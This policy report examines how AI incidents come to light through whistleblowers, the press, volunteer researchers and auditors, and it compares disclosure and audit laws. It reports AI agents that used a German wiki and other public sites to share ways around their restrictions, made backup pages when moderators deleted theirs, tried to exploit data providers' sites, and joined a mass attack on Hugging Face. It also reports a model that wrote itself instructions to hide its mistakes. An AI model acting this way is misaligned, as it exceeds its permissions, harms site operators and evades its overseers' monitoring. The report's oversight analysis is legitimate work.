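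Employees of developers covered by SB 315 can use Illinois's general Whistleblower Act. Unlike the special protection in SB 53, the Act's protection does not depend on an employee's job, and it covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety as well as violations of the law.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It is the only one of these laws that expressly protects some disclosures to the public, including through the press. A worker who has reported a breach to the authorities can go public if the authorities take no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. A worker can go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may cause an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or that the authorities are unlikely to deal with it effectively.

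| | California | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Safety staff under SB 53; all employees under the general law | Employees | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants, through national laws |
| What they can report | Violations of law; for safety staff, also substantial dangers from catastrophic risk | Violations of law and substantial dangers to employees or the public | Breaches of the AI Act |
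| To whom | Officials and responsible people inside the company | Officials and responsible people inside the company | Internal channels and authorities |
| Disclosure to the press | Not covered | Not covered | Covered under certain conditions |

Employees' legal protection for speaking to the press depends heavily on where they work. If an engineer in Dublin reasonably believes that a developer has broken the AI Act, tells the authorities and hears nothing for three months, she can then speak to a newspaper with legal protection. A colleague in San Francisco who did the same would probably have no protection under California's whistleblower laws for speaking to the reporter. Most of the largest developers have their headquarters and much of their research staff in the United States.

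Confidentiality agreements add to the risk. Companies have good reason to use them, since a departing researcher could take trade secrets to a rival. But the same agreement can stop someone from describing a safety failure. California bars contracts that prevent the disclosures its whistleblower laws protect, but those laws do not cover disclosures to reporters.

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Within days OpenAI said it would not take back those shares, and it released most former employees from the promise. SB 53 did not yet exist, and even now it might not prevent such an agreement if employees remained free to speak to officials. Press coverage gave former employees more freedom to talk about the company, which no regulator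 had done.

Anonymity is the practical protection for most American employees who talk to a reporter. It is fragile because a company can search its records for whoever opened a document, and only a few people may have known about the incident. Officials can also weaken it by demanding names, as Alabama did in its subpoena to OpenAI.

### Errors, blind spots and justified secrecy

Because the press depends heavily on leaks, a lack of stories about a developer is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong. Its staff may keep quiet because they are loyal, frightened or well paid, or they may not have read the logs that would show a problem. Those who do leak may have a grievance, or may release only the documents that support one side. Reporters can try to confirm an account with other people, but unlike a court, they can't order a company to hand over the remaining documents.

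Technical mistakes in press coverage can change what an incident seems to show. Gulf News reported Google's claim that Gemini disconnected after identifying that it had reached real companies' systems, while Complex reported that it stopped after confirming that it had access. If Gulf News is right, the model may have recognised a boundary and respected it, but on Complex's account it may simply have finished its task. Complex also wrote that Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns Irregular, a claim absent from the other accounts. If that were true, the tests would have been much less independent than they seemed.

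Editors also prefer dramatic stories. This is consistent with the evidence that the media expose a larger share of the biggest frauds than of frauds overall, and that the newspaper effect is concentrated at well-known companies. Frontier developers are well known, so the press will probably be eager to cover an AI agent that hacks into a system. It is less likely to notice that a company has weakened its monitoring or skipped a test, though these failures may give earlier warning of serious harm.

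Newspapers may also have business reasons to go easy on a company. Heese and colleagues cite research by Shapira and Zingales, who found that the local press was reluctant to criticise the chemical company DuPont, an important advertiser, over an environmental scandal. Several large publishers now license their articles to AI developers. News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, signed such an agreement with OpenAI in 2024. Other publishers have a reason to be harsh. *The New York Times*, for example, sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023. These interests don't prove that either publisher has slanted its coverage, but they give readers reason to compare accounts from several outlets.

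Some secrecy is justified, because a story about an unfixed security flaw can tell criminals where to look. Security researchers usually tell the affected organisation first and publish after it has had time to fix the flaw, often 90 days. Reporters can also hold back a story or leave out the technical details. A public-disclosure rule for AI incidents could allow a similar delay that ends once the flaw is fixed. Irregular said in September that it had fixed all known problems on its side weeks earlier. By the time the Journal asked, Google had little security reason to keep the break-ins quiet, unless one of the three companies still had an unfixed flaw.

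## Independent researchers who find what was not reported

In late August 2026, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, two researchers searching the internet for AI agents acting without permission, came across DseWiki, a nearly dormant German-language site for programmers. Anyone can edit its pages, and thousands of agents had been editing them. The researchers worked from the site's public records, without leaked documents or access to a model. Reuters first reported the story on September 4, the day they released their findings (Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*).

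### The German wiki

Von Arx runs Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, and Slade Byrd is a quantitative trader who became an AI researcher. With Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, they counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents between May 11 and July 2, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives higher totals of 18,000 messages under 3,700 names, which may include the agents' edits to neighbouring wikis. The agents chose their own names, so neither count of agents is exact.

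The researchers think the agents were asked to answer difficult research questions by reading the web, without posting anything. The agents used the wiki to exchange answers and ways around their restrictions. They first tried to edit a group of German-language wikis on May 11 and succeeded on May 24, according to the technology site tbreak. The wiki's moderator noticed what looked like spam on June 2 (Business Today, 2026) and began deleting the pages later that month. The agents responded by making backup pages.

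About half the agents had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Much of the activity in the server logs came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and the logs also recorded repeated visits by OpenAI employees. None of this was proof, since anyone can choose a username or rent a server from Microsoft. The researchers also couldn't see the agents' written reasoning, which only OpenAI had, and they acknowledged that some of their conclusions were educated guesses. OpenAI confirmed the next day that the agents were its own.

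### When OpenAI knew

The researchers believe OpenAI discovered the wiki while its agents were still using it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to the company. Clark (2026), a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, quotes the researchers in his newsletter, *Import AI 472*, as writing that it "plummeted" a day after OpenAI found out. In a letter to the company, US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote that, on the researchers' evidence, OpenAI knew by June. The evidence is circumstantial, but it is unlikely that thousands of agents stopped for some other reason the day after those visits.

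People familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks" before September 4 and kept it quiet while dealing with the attack on Hugging Face. Both accounts could be right if engineers stopped the agents in June and senior officials heard about it later. Four people also said that some inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to investigate such activity more widely. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

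In its September 5 statement, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI didn't say when it found out. On August 31, it had replied to Representative Greg Casar, who had asked how many times its models had gained unauthorised access to the internet. According to Casar (2026), a footnote in the reply acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but neither described nor counted them. The footnote may have referred to the wiki, but the words Casar quotes don't establish this.

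OpenAI's statement is clearer about how the company had classified the episode. It had treated misalignment mostly as a research question to cover in publications such as system cards, and it considered the wiki episode similar to behaviour it had already described there. The Hugging Face attack had affected another company's security, so OpenAI followed its normal security incident procedure and publicly disclosed the attack the day after it connected its models to it. How OpenAI classified an incident therefore largely determined whether the public heard about it promptly.

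The distinction has some basis, because nobody has shown that the agents stole anything from the wiki. But the researchers found that, besides posting messages, the agents had tried to tamper with the site. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, considered this attempted hacking, a description OpenAI disputed. The wiki's operator also spent hours cleaning up. A company that classifies such behaviour as research can easily overlook the people whose website was affected.

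### The report to the European Commission

On September 7 the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not say when the report arrived. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody has explained which obligation the company filed it under.

Without those two facts, outsiders can't tell whether the report was late, or whether OpenAI had to file one at all. If OpenAI knew by June 30, the Code of Practice's five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach would have ended by July 5, and the 15-day deadline for other serious harm by July 15. If the company learned of the activity only on August 24, a report filed on September 7 would have met the longer deadline. But the episode may not have met the definition of either kind of incident. It is also unclear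 whether the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had put on the market. If they didn't, the AI Act's exemption for research and testing might have applied. OpenAI may have filed the report as a precaution.

TNW also writes that none of the monitoring in place caught the agents, and that outside researchers found them. But if the researchers are right about the visits in June, OpenAI did notice the agents and did not disclose them. The wiki case would then be good evidence of whether developers report such behaviour when the law is unclear, but little evidence of whether they can detect it.

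Benton (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki*, reports that some members of the European Parliament concluded that the AI Office should use its new powers and not rely on companies to report themselves. On September 16, OpenAI published a voluntary framework for reporting misalignment, and The New York Times reported that day that the company had disclosed six more incidents.

### More sites and earlier traces

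Once the researchers published their findings, others knew what to look for. Volunteers began finding more sites within hours, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Many searched for text, usernames or obscure questions that also appeared on the German wiki.

Five days after the first story, Satter and Seetharaman compared the findings of six investigators or groups (*OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*). Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI had counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, Von Arx's group had listed 23, and software developer Kenneth Russell DeGraff had found at least 10. The sites included a chemistry wiki set up by a schoolteacher in 2008 and link shorteners run by two universities. Reuters could not verify every claim, but all the investigators it spoke to put the number above 10.

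OpenAI did not say how many sites its agents had used. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, including DseWiki, said the company had not contacted him. So at that point, site operators were more likely to hear from volunteers or reporters than from OpenAI.

Transluce, an independent AI research laboratory, found earlier activity in a different set of public records, the results kept by urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses for threats. According to the summary of these findings in *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), agents with ordinary data-retrieval tasks tried to exploit weaknesses in data providers' sites on three occasions between May 25 and June 21, after normal requests failed. The targets were a university's digital library, a site for American public statistics and an Australian government health agency. None of the attempts succeeded.

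Transluce linked two of the three attempts to the same group of OpenAI agents because the targets, tactics and timing matched. This link to OpenAI is weaker than the one for DseWiki, where the company confirmed its role. Transluce found the same pattern of behaviour as early as March 6, more than two months before the first attempt to edit the German wikis. It concluded that its evidence was consistent with models learning this behaviour over successive training runs, but did not prove it.

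### The dark figure

Criminologists use the term "dark figure" for crimes that never appear in official statistics. For AI, the dark figure is the gap between the incidents that occur and those that are disclosed. As Von Arx told Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there." An incident can go undisclosed because nobody noticed it or because those who noticed it said nothing. The wiki episode was not disclosed until September.

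This gap makes published incidents a poor way to compare developers. The table shows two invented companies.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that occur | 100 | 30 |
| Share that the developer detects | 50% | 90% |
| Share of those that it discloses | 40% | 100% |
| Published incidents | 20 | 27 |
| Test and training runs | 10 million | 1 million |
| Actual incidents per million runs | 10 | 30 |

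Developer A has had more than three times as many incidents as Developer B but has published fewer. Its rate of incidents per run is still lower, because it runs far more agents. An outsider could not calculate either developer's rate from published incidents without also knowing how many runs took place and what share of incidents was published.

Lemieux and Abouzeid studied 18 incidents from 2026, selecting only cases that someone had both observed and disclosed, so they could not estimate how common such behaviour is. OpenAI likewise warned against using its misalignment reports to infer how often misalignment occurs.

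The researchers found one source that included the total number of runs needed to calculate a rate, a report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking evaluation, or about 8 percent. But the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of their developers' safeguards, so the rate can't be applied to the millions of runs inside a company.

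Public databases can add errors. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an incident monitor that uses AI to summarise news reports, and the wiki case appears in it at least three times. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the episode to spring 2024, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates its start to May 2023. Both dates are wrong, so a count of entries by year would include the case in 2023 and 2024. A third entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combines the case with the attack on Hugging Face.

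Comparing independent searches can sometimes show how much is still missing. Suppose two people search separately and find 18 and 20 sites, with 12 on both lists. The second person found 12 of the first person's 18 sites, or two thirds, so the 20 sites on the second list are probably about two thirds of all the sites. That suggests a total of about 30, of which the two have found 26. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The method would probably underestimate the total here, because many investigators searched for the same text from the same wiki and would tend to find the same sites and miss the same ones.

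Criminologists found some of the crime that police records missed by asking a random sample of people whether they had been victims, whether or not they had told the police. Such surveys would work less well for AI agents, because victims may not notice an intrusion. It would be better for someone outside the company to examine a random sample of its agents' runs, which requires the company's cooperation or a legal power to demand it.

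### The Volkswagen emissions tests

Outside researchers have exposed much larger failures than the wiki episode. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit that relies heavily on charitable foundations, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of diesel cars on American roads. The work cost well under $100,000. The council expected cars built for strict American limits to be clean, and hoped to use them as an example for Europe.

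The engineers used portable instruments to measure nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs, from two Volkswagens and a BMW. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and the other 5 to 20 times, while the BMW mostly stayed within it. Yet both Volkswagens passed the standard test in the California air regulator's laboratory. Volkswagen had installed software that detected the test and fully applied the emission controls only during it.

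The engineers published their results in May 2014. California's regulator opened an investigation, and Volkswagen blamed technical problems. The company began a recall that December, but the regulator tested the repaired cars and found they still emitted too much. Volkswagen admitted using the software in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models for sale. The EPA issued a formal notice of violation on September 18, sixteen months after the study. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

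The engineers could prove their case because anyone could obtain the cars, and the law set a numerical limit for the gases they measured. They also had the support of a regulator with its own laboratory and the power to keep new models off the market. Without that regulator, Volkswagen might have kept blaming technical problems, as it did for more than a year.

OpenAI responded much faster to the wiki findings. It confirmed them within a day and published its reporting framework 12 days after the story. But regulators had weaker grounds to act, because no law set a limit that the agents had clearly exceeded.

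### Access, money and legal protection

The wiki researchers could work without OpenAI's permission because the agents had left thousands of messages on a public site, many under names that pointed to the company. Outsiders would have much more trouble finding agents that used private services or uninformative names and linking them to a developer.

Researchers who want to test a model need access to it and some assurance that the company won't punish them. A developer's terms of service may forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, which safety tests often involve. The company can suspend the researcher's account or threaten to sue. Since 2022, US federal prosecutors have had a policy against charging people under the main computer-crime law for good-faith security research, but the policy doesn't stop companies from suing.

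*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers commit not to take legal action against researchers who test models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find, and not to suspend those researchers' accounts. Developers could let an independent body, such as a group of universities, decide who qualifies, which would prevent developers from favouring friendly researchers.

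Some companies already allow limited testing. In OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a developer says it permits and encourages good-faith testing through its bug bounty. But a bug bounty may cover only conventional security flaws, which would exclude, for instance, research showing that a model deceives its users. The company also usually decides when researchers may publish.

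The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* goes further by requiring signatories to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain conditions, such as leaving confidential user data alone, and can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days. This is close to what Longpre and colleagues wanted, but companies set the criteria for choosing evaluators, and the access excludes unreleased models. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also supported safe harbours for outside researchers, but the legislature did not include one in SB 53.

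Researchers also need money that doesn't come from the companies they study. Even a group that takes no company money may hesitate to criticise a developer whose cooperation it needs. David Krueger, who studies responsible AI at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups such as METR have to consider whether they will lose their access if their scrutiny is tough. The wiki researchers had no access to lose. Volunteers are just as free to criticise, but they are unlikely to spend years searching without pay, and they study whatever happens to interest them.

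### Who has to listen

Researchers can always publish what they find, but few officials have to respond. California's Office of Emergency Services can leave reports from the public unread. Members of Congress quickly took up the wiki findings. Senator Blumenthal asked OpenAI to say by September 24 when it had learned of the activity and why it had not disclosed it. But a senator's letter does not compel an answer, and Casar had already complained that OpenAI left many of his own questions unanswered.

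The EU has a more formal route. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a *qualified alert* if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must include the facts and the panel's reasons. Panel members must be independent of AI developers. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company on its behalf.

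An alert can lead to an evaluation of the model under Article 92, so alerts could be valuable to outside researchers, who could give their evidence to the panel and let it make the case to the Commission. But the Act only allows the Commission to use its powers after an alert and does not require it to. The Commission would be easier to hold to account if it had to publish a reasoned reply by a deadline.

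There is no public sign that the panel has issued an alert, and press coverage of the wiki case does not mention one. Messages on an old wiki might not seem like an EU-wide risk, but the panel would have had a stronger argument if it had combined them with the other sites, Transluce's records and the attack on Hugging Face. Together, these suggested that a developer was repeatedly losing control of its agents.

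### What outsiders cannot see

Outside researchers mostly find incidents that leave traces outside the company. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe an incident that probably left no such traces. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of the model wrote instructions to themselves to conceal mistakes, and often followed them. A monitor that covered a fifth of the samples detected this six weeks later. The public knows about it only because OpenAI published it. Such behaviour could be a better warning of serious danger than thousands of messages on a wiki, but searching the web would not reveal it.

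Developers have good reasons to restrict access to their systems. A criminal can claim to be a researcher, and a company often can't tell the difference from the requests alone. Logs can contain customers' data, trade secrets or details of unfixed security flaws. Outsiders also make mistakes when they see only part of the evidence, and a false accusation can do a company lasting damage. Reuters and the wiki researchers declined to show OpenAI the report before publication, so the company could not correct any errors beforehand.

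These reasons justify tight control over model weights, raw logs and versions of a model without safeguards. They are much weaker grounds for withholding the date a company learned of an incident, the number of similar incidents, or the number of runs it searched to find them. Anthropic's July account included both numbers without the logs.

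## Independent auditors and evaluators

Auditors agree to confidentiality, so they can examine logs and internal documents that a developer has good reason to keep from the public. Everyone else then has to trust the auditor. Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028, and in September 2026 several companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Under most of these schemes, the developer chooses the auditor and usually pays the fee. Economists who studied this arrangement at polluting factories in India found that it worked very badly.

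### Audits, evaluations and investigations

People often use "audit" for three different kinds of review. An *audit of procedure* checks whether the developer did what it promised. An *evaluation of a model* tests whether the model is dangerous, for instance whether it can break into a well-defended network. An *incident investigation* examines what happened in a particular case and why.

In the case of the company that skipped its biologists' test, an auditor who compared the framework with the company's records would notice that the test was missing. An evaluator could run the test and find out whether the model helps with pathogens, but might never learn that the company had promised to run it. An investigator would probably arrive only after something had gone wrong, and would ask who decided to skip the test and what they knew at the time.

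| | Notification duty | Explanation duty | Restoration duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of procedure | Can compare the developer's incident records with its reports, if the audit covers reporting | Can find framework breaches and check the reasons given | Can check whether the developer now does what it promised |
| Evaluation of a model | Cannot show what the developer knew or reported | Can test a claim about the model, such as that it lacks a dangerous ability | Can test whether a repair works |
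| Incident investigation | Can establish when the developer learned of the incident | Can establish the cause | Can judge the repair, if the terms allow it |

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly requires each large developer in the state to hire a third-party auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

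Otherwise, the developer can hire any auditor it chooses. The state does not license auditors or approve the choice. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a consultancy that sells the developer other services could audit it.

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and impose confidentiality. These limits make sense for documents that could help someone steal model weights, but an auditor without notes or copies may struggle to defend a critical finding that the company disputes. The act gives the auditor no express right to interview staff or test a model.

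The auditor must then report in writing whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the requirements. If there were material deviations, the auditor must describe and explain them, give their rationale, and recommend improvements. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for compliance have enough authority. The auditor must disclose conflicts of interest, the methods used and the kind of information reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign the report.

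This is the only one of the three state laws that ensures somebody explains a framework breach that caused no incident. But the words "substantially" and "material" leave the auditor a lot of discretion, so one auditor might mention a single skipped test that another would leave out. The developer does not have to follow the recommendations, and the act sets no deadline for correcting a deviation.

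The developer has 30 days after receiving the auditor's report to publish a summary and a redacted version online. It must also send the redacted version to the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General. The developer chooses what to redact, for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or cybersecurity, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. Officials who request the report also get a redacted version, so they would apparently need another power, such as a subpoena, to read the rest. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, and the first reports might not appear until 2029.

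METR calls this a procedural audit because the act doesn't require the auditor to assess whether a model is safe. Suppose a company's framework requires extra safeguards only for a model that can design a pathogen without human help. If the company releases a model that can do 90 percent of the work and omits those safeguards, the auditor could truthfully report full compliance.

The audit also leaves out the duty to report incidents, which is in a separate section of the act. It covers only the section on frameworks, published model reports and summaries of internal-use risk. The auditor may still come across an unreported incident, since the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents. But nobody has to compare the developer's incident records with the reports the state received. Yet the legislature would accept a federal substitute for its own rules only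 if the substitute included audits of incident reporting.

A large developer that skips the audit altogether faces the same penalties as one that hides an incident.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best causal evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). The Indian state of Gujarat required factories likely to pollute heavily to hire an environmental auditor every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured the factory's emissions and reported them to the state regulator.

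Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a different system for two years. The other factories went on hiring their own auditors. The new system changed four things:

- Each factory got an auditor chosen at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers revisited a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements.
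- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in smoke. In independent measurements, 59 percent exceeded it. Even if every factory the auditors reported was over the limit, 93 of every 100 factories received a clean report, and 52 of those 93, or 56 percent, were over the limit too. The regulator therefore learned almost nothing from a clean report, because a factory with one was only slightly more likely to be within the limit than a factory picked at random.

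The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference came from the incentives and not just from who took the work. The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with those of the other factories, or about a fifth of the typical variation between readings. The worst polluters made most of the reductions.

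The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Part of the improvement may have come from the fee, which was high enough to cover proper measurements. Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish the worst offenders once it knew who they were. Two experts may also interpret the same AI framework differently, whereas repeated measurements of the same chimney should give similar numbers.

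Still, the experiment exposes a weakness in the Illinois rule against fees that depend on the result. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the client for five years. If a harsh first report makes the developer hire someone else, the auditor loses $8 million in expected fees, even though no single fee depended on a finding.

Illinois's emergency agency will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the act. The legislature could improve auditing by letting the agency also charge them for audits, choose the auditors, and pay a second team to repeat some of the work. Because there are so few developers and auditors, choosing auditors at random is probably less important than preventing developers from choosing their own.

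### Europe, California and the FRONTIER Act

Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice should bring in independent external evaluators for each new frontier model. According to METR's summary, they should also bring them in at least every six months for their most capable models. A model "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one is exempt. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release. Where security permits, that access may include the model's written reasoning and a version with few safeguards.

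These evaluators can say whether a model is dangerous, which an Illinois auditor is not asked to do, but they would not normally discover that the company reported an incident late. The AI Office can also evaluate models itself. Of the measures already in force, this power comes closest to Gujarat's repeat measurements, although the Office has not announced using it on the models involved in this year's incidents.

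California Governor Newsom signed two laws on auditors in September 2026. SB 813 sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and AB 1405 creates a registry of evaluators. Neither law appears to require frontier developers to hire evaluators. Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend in November whether the most powerful developers should have to host evaluators, and whether the state should define what counts as an adequate audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

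The state is organising the auditing profession before deciding who must hire auditors. That could prevent a rush of unqualified auditors if audits later become mandatory. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who worked on both laws, pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. Competence standards do not remove that conflict of interest.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte dated July 22, would go much further. Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois, except that the auditor would also have access to staff and systems. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also need a licensed independent verification organisation.

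This organisation would judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough, including for models used only inside the company. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test addresses safety but could still permit a lot of danger. For example, a model expected to produce $200 billion in benefits would pass even with a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, because the expected loss is $100 billion.

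The verification organisation would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or would do about the recommendations, and the organisation would then have seven days to say whether that was adequate. These deadlines would apply to the response, not to the corrective action itself, which the department could make compulsory through additional rules. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend work on the model.

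The department could also order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings, much like Gujarat's repeat measurements, or to follow up a critical safety incident. Either would be valuable, and a follow-up assessment could start an investigation without the company's invitation. The bill also defines an incident more broadly than the states do, and includes loss of control even when nobody is injured.

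But the developer would still choose its verification organisation from those with a licence. Victims of a catastrophe could sue the organisation only over death or serious injury, and would have to show wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The sponsors may have feared that nobody would do the job without this protection, since one disaster could bankrupt a small evaluator. The main penalty for bad work would be losing the licence. An organisation could lose it if a model it had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction.

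Congress does not appear to have passed the bill. Even if it did, the first assessments might be years away, because very large developers would have a year to comply after the department licensed the first organisation with room for clients. The bill would also restrict state rules on audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what this clause targets, so Illinois could lose its audit requirement before anyone had carried out an audit.

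### The accord and the embedded evaluators

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is voluntary, and nobody can sue a company for not using an independent auditor or evaluator. Press accounts differ on how much the companies promised. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* says the signatories committed to independent external auditors. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) says the president encouraged them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator".

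The companies' own pledges are more specific. Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. Embedded evaluators could watch a model during training and see how staff respond to warnings. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator seeking this work, but its argument is sound because one of the models involved was never going to be released.

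Evaluators have set out conditions for doing the job properly. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which says that evaluators should control what they write, accept no reward that depends on their findings, and have no other significant business with the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says evaluators should try to verify or disprove the developer's safety claims.

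Anthropic's first choice, the consultancy Accenture, does not seem to meet the condition on other business. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies have had a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. Accenture may still do honest work, and a large firm can supply staff that a small nonprofit can't. But if its evaluators write a damaging report, it could lose much more than the evaluation fee. Anthropic says it is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would bring their own funding, which would remove the financial part of the problem.

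In October OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks. It had just dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were dismissed over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and an embedded evaluator learns much less if staff are unwilling to talk.

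| Scheme | What it checks | Who chooses the auditor | Independent re-check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Procedure | Developer | None required | Enacted; audits from 2028 |
| EU Code | Model | Developer | AI Office can evaluate the model | In force for signatories |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Standards and a registry for evaluators | Developer, by contract | None known | Signed September 2026; no apparent duty to hire an evaluator |
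| FRONTIER Act | Procedure and adequacy of precautions | Developer, from licensed organisations for the second check | Commerce Department can order one | Proposed |
| Accord and pledges | Whatever the parties agree | Developer | None required | Voluntary; Anthropic has named Accenture, and OpenAI was finalising contracts in October |

None of these schemes assigns auditors or pays them from a common fund.

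### The investigation at OpenAI

The industry has come closest to an independent incident investigation with the one OpenAI invited after the attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits between July 29 and August 16, and published a joint report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

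The investigators had unusually good access to what the agents wrote. OpenAI gave them the messages from an unauthorised board that the agents had set up, and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the model that had driven most of the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers. Nor could they search the company's systems themselves.

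OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could miss agents that had helped in less obvious ways. After the investigators described the limits of the data in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts covering nearly every agent that had used the main board. To check the coverage, the investigators took 100 random messages and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board.

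The evaluators also learned much that the public did not know. METR counted about 700 attackers among some 1,200 agents, which exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. People had previously believed that only one or two agents attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), though OpenAI had already described the message board at a security conference.

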